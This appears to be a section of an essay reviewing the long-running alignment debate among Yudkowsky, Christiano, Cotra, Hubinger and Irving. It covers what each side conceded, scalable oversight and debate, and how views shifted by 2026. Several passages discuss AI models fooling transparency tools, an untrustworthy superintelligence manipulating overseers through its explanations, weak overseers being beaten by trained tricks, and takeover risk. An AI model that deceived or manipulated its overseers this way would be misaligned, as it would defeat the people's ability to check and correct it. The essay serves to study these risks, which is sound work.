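The most important disagreement about pace is about what happens when AI does AI research. METR examined this from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Newsroom America reports its finding that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist (2024) offers one interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continued into 2026. Adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain why OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI could do little research, and why Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

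If AI is responsible, a doubling without an immediate explosion is roughly what Christiano predicted, but it doesn't show that the process will stay gradual. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly favours an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately favours an accelerating feedback loop after that, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back. Christiano had also predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. METR's assessment covers AI research as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether alignment is keeping up.

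Ngo's forecast about mathematics has come true, but in a way that partly favours Yudkowsky, because the abilities did not stay as separate as Ngo had hoped. OpenAI said it had reached gold at the Olympiad "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", and companies now sell general models that can do mathematics, coding and office work. But general models have also become very capable without any of them taking over the world, which many people would not have expected from Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars.

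In 2021, Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky would not expect superhuman theorem-proving before AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he did not expect AI to design microscopic machines that could carry out a pivotal act before then. Claude and Levent Alpöge completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This does not affect Yudkowsky's central claim, because no AI is known to have designed such machines.

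## What each side conceded, and whether the objections were judged answerable

In 2018, Yudkowsky objected to almost every part of Christiano's scheme but still recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", and wished Christiano knew how to use more. Others in the dispute similarly admired an idea, or wanted it funded, while expecting it to fall far short of making powerful AI safe.

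### What Yudkowsky praised, and what he would have funded

In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's thinking still excited him, though he didn't think it worked in its present state. He conceded the same about his own institute's work: "I can't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI." He found it odd that other people expected to have a nearly workable scheme already. He thought a sensible researcher would have a map of the big unsolved areas, and ideas that dealt with a few problems, raised new ones and left most of the rest untouched. He therefore considered it a large and unusual accomplishment to have even one idea that directly addressed a real difficulty, such as the insight that a trustworthy imitation of a person would avoid many of the usual disasters.

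He was less clear about whether anyone could repair the scheme. He wrote that his objections pointed to a fundamental failure and not just a need for further insights, then added, "But who knows what further insights may really bring?" Christiano replied that nobody was claiming to have finished, and that the main question was which directions were most promising.

Yudkowsky's comments on Cotra's draft in March 2021 were much more positive than she had expected. The draft said that most MIRI researchers probably considered work like hers very unpromising or even harmful, which Yudkowsky thought was unfair. He said that every year or two he asked Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, whether Olah had all the resources he could use. He also kept reminding Open Philanthropy that he wished it could spend a billion dollars on that research. Cotra rewrote the passage to credit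 him with "cautious relative optimism" about something in the general area of her proposal, and he endorsed the new wording. His optimism was relative to his low opinion of most other alignment work outside MIRI.

Yudkowsky also approved of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper in which Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model to write better summaries by having people compare its attempts. He noted that the method did not involve looking inside the model, but he liked it as a more efficient way to apply pressure from outside. He said that if he saw another proposal as good as this and Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

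He still did not expect the work to succeed. Even if researchers learned to see what a system was thinking, he expected "a couple of warning lights before you went on ahead anyways and died". He had felt the same way about Goodfellow's work on adversarial examples, which he would have funded just as generously.

Cotra wanted experiments with models that were more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, people with no medical training might teach a model to give health advice, and doctors would then judge the advice. She thought a training method that worked there had a good chance of still working once models knew more than any doctor.

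Yudkowsky replied that researchers would have to hedge this idea very carefully. The model in the experiment might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, and the training might apply much less optimisation than a later system would. The experiment might also use the same kinds of situation throughout, whereas a powerful AI would change the world it acted in. He wanted researchers to list every such condition that had held in the experiment and might have been necessary for its success.

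He thought such experiments had some use. He agreed with Cotra that it would be better to meet problems like deception while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers had time to study them. In these comments he accepted that people could learn from early failures, though in 2022 Christiano accused him of often writing as if nobody could.

By September 2021 Yudkowsky sounded gloomier. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called Christiano's foundational ideas "all wrong", but said that few other people were trying to develop any and that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right". He expected Olah to get far too little done, far too late. He doubted that more money for the field as a whole would help, because it seemed to produce more low-quality work. He had no research plan to offer instead, and asked what other people were supposed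 to do when he wasn't sure what to try himself.

One invitee suggested that people could vet difficult work if AI helped them check the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky answered that he had seen no plausible account of how thoughts people could oversee would combine into powerful results they could trust but not oversee. An untrustworthy superintelligence might manipulate people through its explanations, so they would need some reason to trust it before they could safely read them.

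The invitee explained that people would do the work as they would have without AI, and use AI to speed up only the parts they knew how to check. The plan therefore did not start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this would take far too long, because somebody would steal the code for a more dangerous system and end the world decades earlier. This objection is weaker than his first, since it leaves open that the slow method might be safe. But he also expected the speedup to introduce errors, because gradient descent would not make the fast system a perfect copy of the slow one.

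### What Christiano and Hubinger conceded

Christiano accepted in 2018 that informed oversight and worst-case reliability were hard problems, but he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He felt he was making steady progress, and he did not think alignment was hard in the way that P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is hard.

He also argued that MIRI would face the same difficulties unless it gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. He wasn't sure whether trying to beat Google to AGI without it was more promising than trying to prove that P and NP differ. A commenter who explained MIRI's outlook replied that Soares did not expect to give it up altogether. Soares thought that an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, would most likely combine ordinary machine learning with quite different-looking methods. On this account,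 the two sides mainly disagreed about how much people could do with the machine-learning tools of 2018.

Christiano said he would give up hope if critics convinced him that one of these problems was insoluble. They could hardly do so, since nobody knows how to show that every possible method fails. He also asked a reader to count further delays in the task-splitting experiments against him, which was a more practical test.

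In the comments on her draft, Cotra said that Christiano was probably attempting something impossible. She thought he assumed a system was unsafe unless there was an argument in advance that it was safe, and that a less strict method based on how models actually behave might work. Hubinger agreed that Christiano's aim was probably impossible and called this one of his biggest disagreements with him. Both still wanted the work to continue, because finding out how much of it was possible would teach people a lot. Their views were closer to Christiano's than this suggests, since he gave his search for a method only a 25–50% chance of success that year.

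Hubinger also changed his mind about part of Cotra's proposal. He had worried that researchers who tried to make GPT-3 useful would spend most of their time on product engineering, and preferred asking them to make it honest. Cotra answered that work on honesty might correct mistakes people could already notice, while the interesting problem was getting a model to add to what people knew. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and was now more convinced.

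Cotra and Hubinger disagreed about transparency tools. Cotra was wary of rewarding models for looking good on them, because training might then find ways to fool the tools. Hubinger thought the risk was manageable because he expected gradient descent not to be capable enough to find ways to fool a good overseer. Google's accident with the penalty on written reasoning somewhat supports Cotra's worry, though such reasoning is easier to change than a model's internal workings.

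By 2022 Christiano conceded more about the field as a whole. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, and that people tended to choose research they could do over research that would help. He wrote that scientists usually pick problems that seem just within reach, but people chose alignment because it was important, so nobody had made sure it was soluble.

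### Whether a plan has to work as written

Christiano's strongest complaint in the same post was about what a criticism has to show. Yudkowsky often found fault with one way of carrying out an idea, such as a particular use of transparency tools in training. But researchers will choose the details later, when they know more. In symbols, a proponent only needs to claim that

∃*v* ∀*s* Safe(*v*, *s*)

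or that there is some version *v* of the method that stays safe whatever strategy *s* the AI tries. Refuting one version leaves this claim standing. A critic has to give some reason to expect the same fault in every version, or at least in every version that people are likely to find. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was rightly open-minded about what future AI systems might think of, but didn't extend the same openness to future researchers.

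This is a fair criticism of arguments that stop at the first flaw. But Yudkowsky accepted that a safe version exists, and thought a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain one. He told Cotra that people would not find such a clean solution in time. The field had taken decades to replace the sigmoid, a simple mathematical function inside neural networks, with an even simpler one that worked better. Researchers also have to choose *v* before the AI chooses *s*. They can revise the method after each early failure, but not after a fatal one.

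In Irving's 2026 account to 80,000 Hours, Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several flaws in the rules and quickly fixed each one, until she got stuck on obfuscated arguments. Rejecting debate because of the early flaws would have been premature, but obfuscated arguments have been much harder to fix. Irving helped design the 2025 protocol that answers one form of the problem under strong assumptions, but he still said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

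Soares argued the critics' side in March 2022, in a discussion that MIRI opened after publishing the last of its 2021 conversations. He asked the more hopeful participants to describe at least one successful future in full detail. He said that people usually reason about the future by listing properties it might have, and can lose track of which ones are incompatible. For example, showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that a number can be both.

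The same mistake is easy to make with probabilities. Suppose half of all training methods are cheap enough to compete and half are reliable enough to trust. The share that are both could be anything from zero to half, and a single detailed example would show that it isn't zero. Yudkowsky had asked for much the same thing in 2018, when he requested one consistent setting of all the scheme's variables.

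Shah answered that he thought about many possible futures at once and saw no reason to single one out. Christiano said he worked with something like random samples of the future, each very unlikely in its details. When he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a sample, Yudkowsky would see it as breaking a general rule about how AI must behave, while others would see a story that was improbable only because it was specific.

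Another participant pointed out that the example did not have to be likely, because its purpose was to check that the hopeful assumptions fit together. Shah agreed that this was useful and said he had tried to do it with debate. But Yudkowsky had wanted so much detail that Shah ended up describing a much less efficient version than he expected anyone to use.

Soares's request was reasonable. Because Hubinger had described his plan for myopic training in detail, for example, readers could see where it was weakest.

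Christiano doubted that surviving worlds would have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, and put more weight on having several independent ways to succeed. If five approaches each had a 10% chance and their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If they all depended on overseers noticing the same kind of deception, that chance would stay close to 10%. Irving's account suggests that such shared failure is a real danger, because he thinks obfuscated arguments could defeat debate, amplification and any other method in which models help supervise stronger models.

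A later reviewer of Christiano's post defended Yudkowsky's standard by recalling a comparison with rockets. If engineers have overlooked something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. The reviewer therefore saw uncertainty about alignment as a reason for more worry, even without a strong argument that any particular problem would be fatal.

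### Who has moved since 2022

Yudkowsky and Soares have not become more hopeful. They titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now campaigns for governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

Christiano changed his method more than his aim, and by the time of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he was working on a new kind of proof system that would explain why a model behaves as it does. He may also have moved towards Yudkowsky on the pace of progress. In 2026 a commenter on a reassessment of Yudkowsky's list reported that Christiano now saw only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. The report is second-hand, and even a fast takeoff by this definition need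 not involve the sudden jump that Yudkowsky described.

Hubinger now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably choose Claude. He remained very worried about future models, because people can still check what current ones are doing by reading their output. He compared his estimates of three dangers from early 2024 with what had happened since:

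| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text on a very large scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the greatest worry, and hardly encountered yet |

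The first row supports Hubinger's 2021 argument that a model can predict far-sighted people without adopting their goals. He says that models trained only to predict have so far remained predictors, even at a much larger scale. But developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, and he worries most about the kind that rewards success over long periods. Training a model to run a business for profit, for example, rewards it for gathering resources and influence.

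He had also come to accept a standard close to Yudkowsky's. He wrote that once people can no longer tell whether a model is aligned, developers will need a training process they can trust to work the first time. His list of necessary research includes scalable oversight and transparency but not myopic training. He thinks it may soon be possible to get scalable oversight "off the ground", so he evidently doesn't think anyone has yet.

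Hubinger also supports using AI to do much of the remaining alignment research, though he warns that developers would first have to align that AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that AIs doing this research may make mistakes unlike human ones and offer solutions whose arguments people can't evaluate. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement among independent people.

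Irving has done something close to what Yudkowsky asked of researchers in 2021. In 2025 he and three co-authors wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists the conditions under which debate could make an AI research agent safe. The agent must become good at debating, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest once it is in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors. Each condition leaves research problems to solve. In March 2026 The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* described him as optimistic that people could solve the major problems "in the fullness of time".

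Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. He told 80,000 Hours later in 2026 that none of the scalable oversight methods in use was certain to work at scale. Current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them may reveal little about systems that could argue for hundreds of turns. He also compared an overseer that doesn't improve to a Go opponent of fixed strength. A program that trains against that opponent for long enough learns tricks that beat it, then loses badly to a strong player.

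AI companies combine scalable oversight with close monitoring and with training meant to give models a good character. Irving said this mixture "could work" but seemed "very dicey". If a perfect superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its own training, he said, the companies' present algorithms might be good enough. In reality, weaker models have to supervise stronger ones, and nobody knows whether that will work. This problem closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2018 objection that the scheme needed an aligned superintelligence to begin with. Irving still hoped that a model that started close enough to good behaviour would be drawn further towards it, as Christiano had argued with his ravine analogy.

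Irving has since co-founded Resolution, which researches both scalable oversight and agent foundations, MIRI's old subject. Asked by the interviewer when AI development should slow down, he answered, "Now." He thought that a pause of even a few months might let companies use safer training methods that were two to ten times slower. He is looking for a method that could work if governments held back competition. Christiano wanted one that could survive open competition, so in 2018 he all but ruled out a tenfold slowdown.
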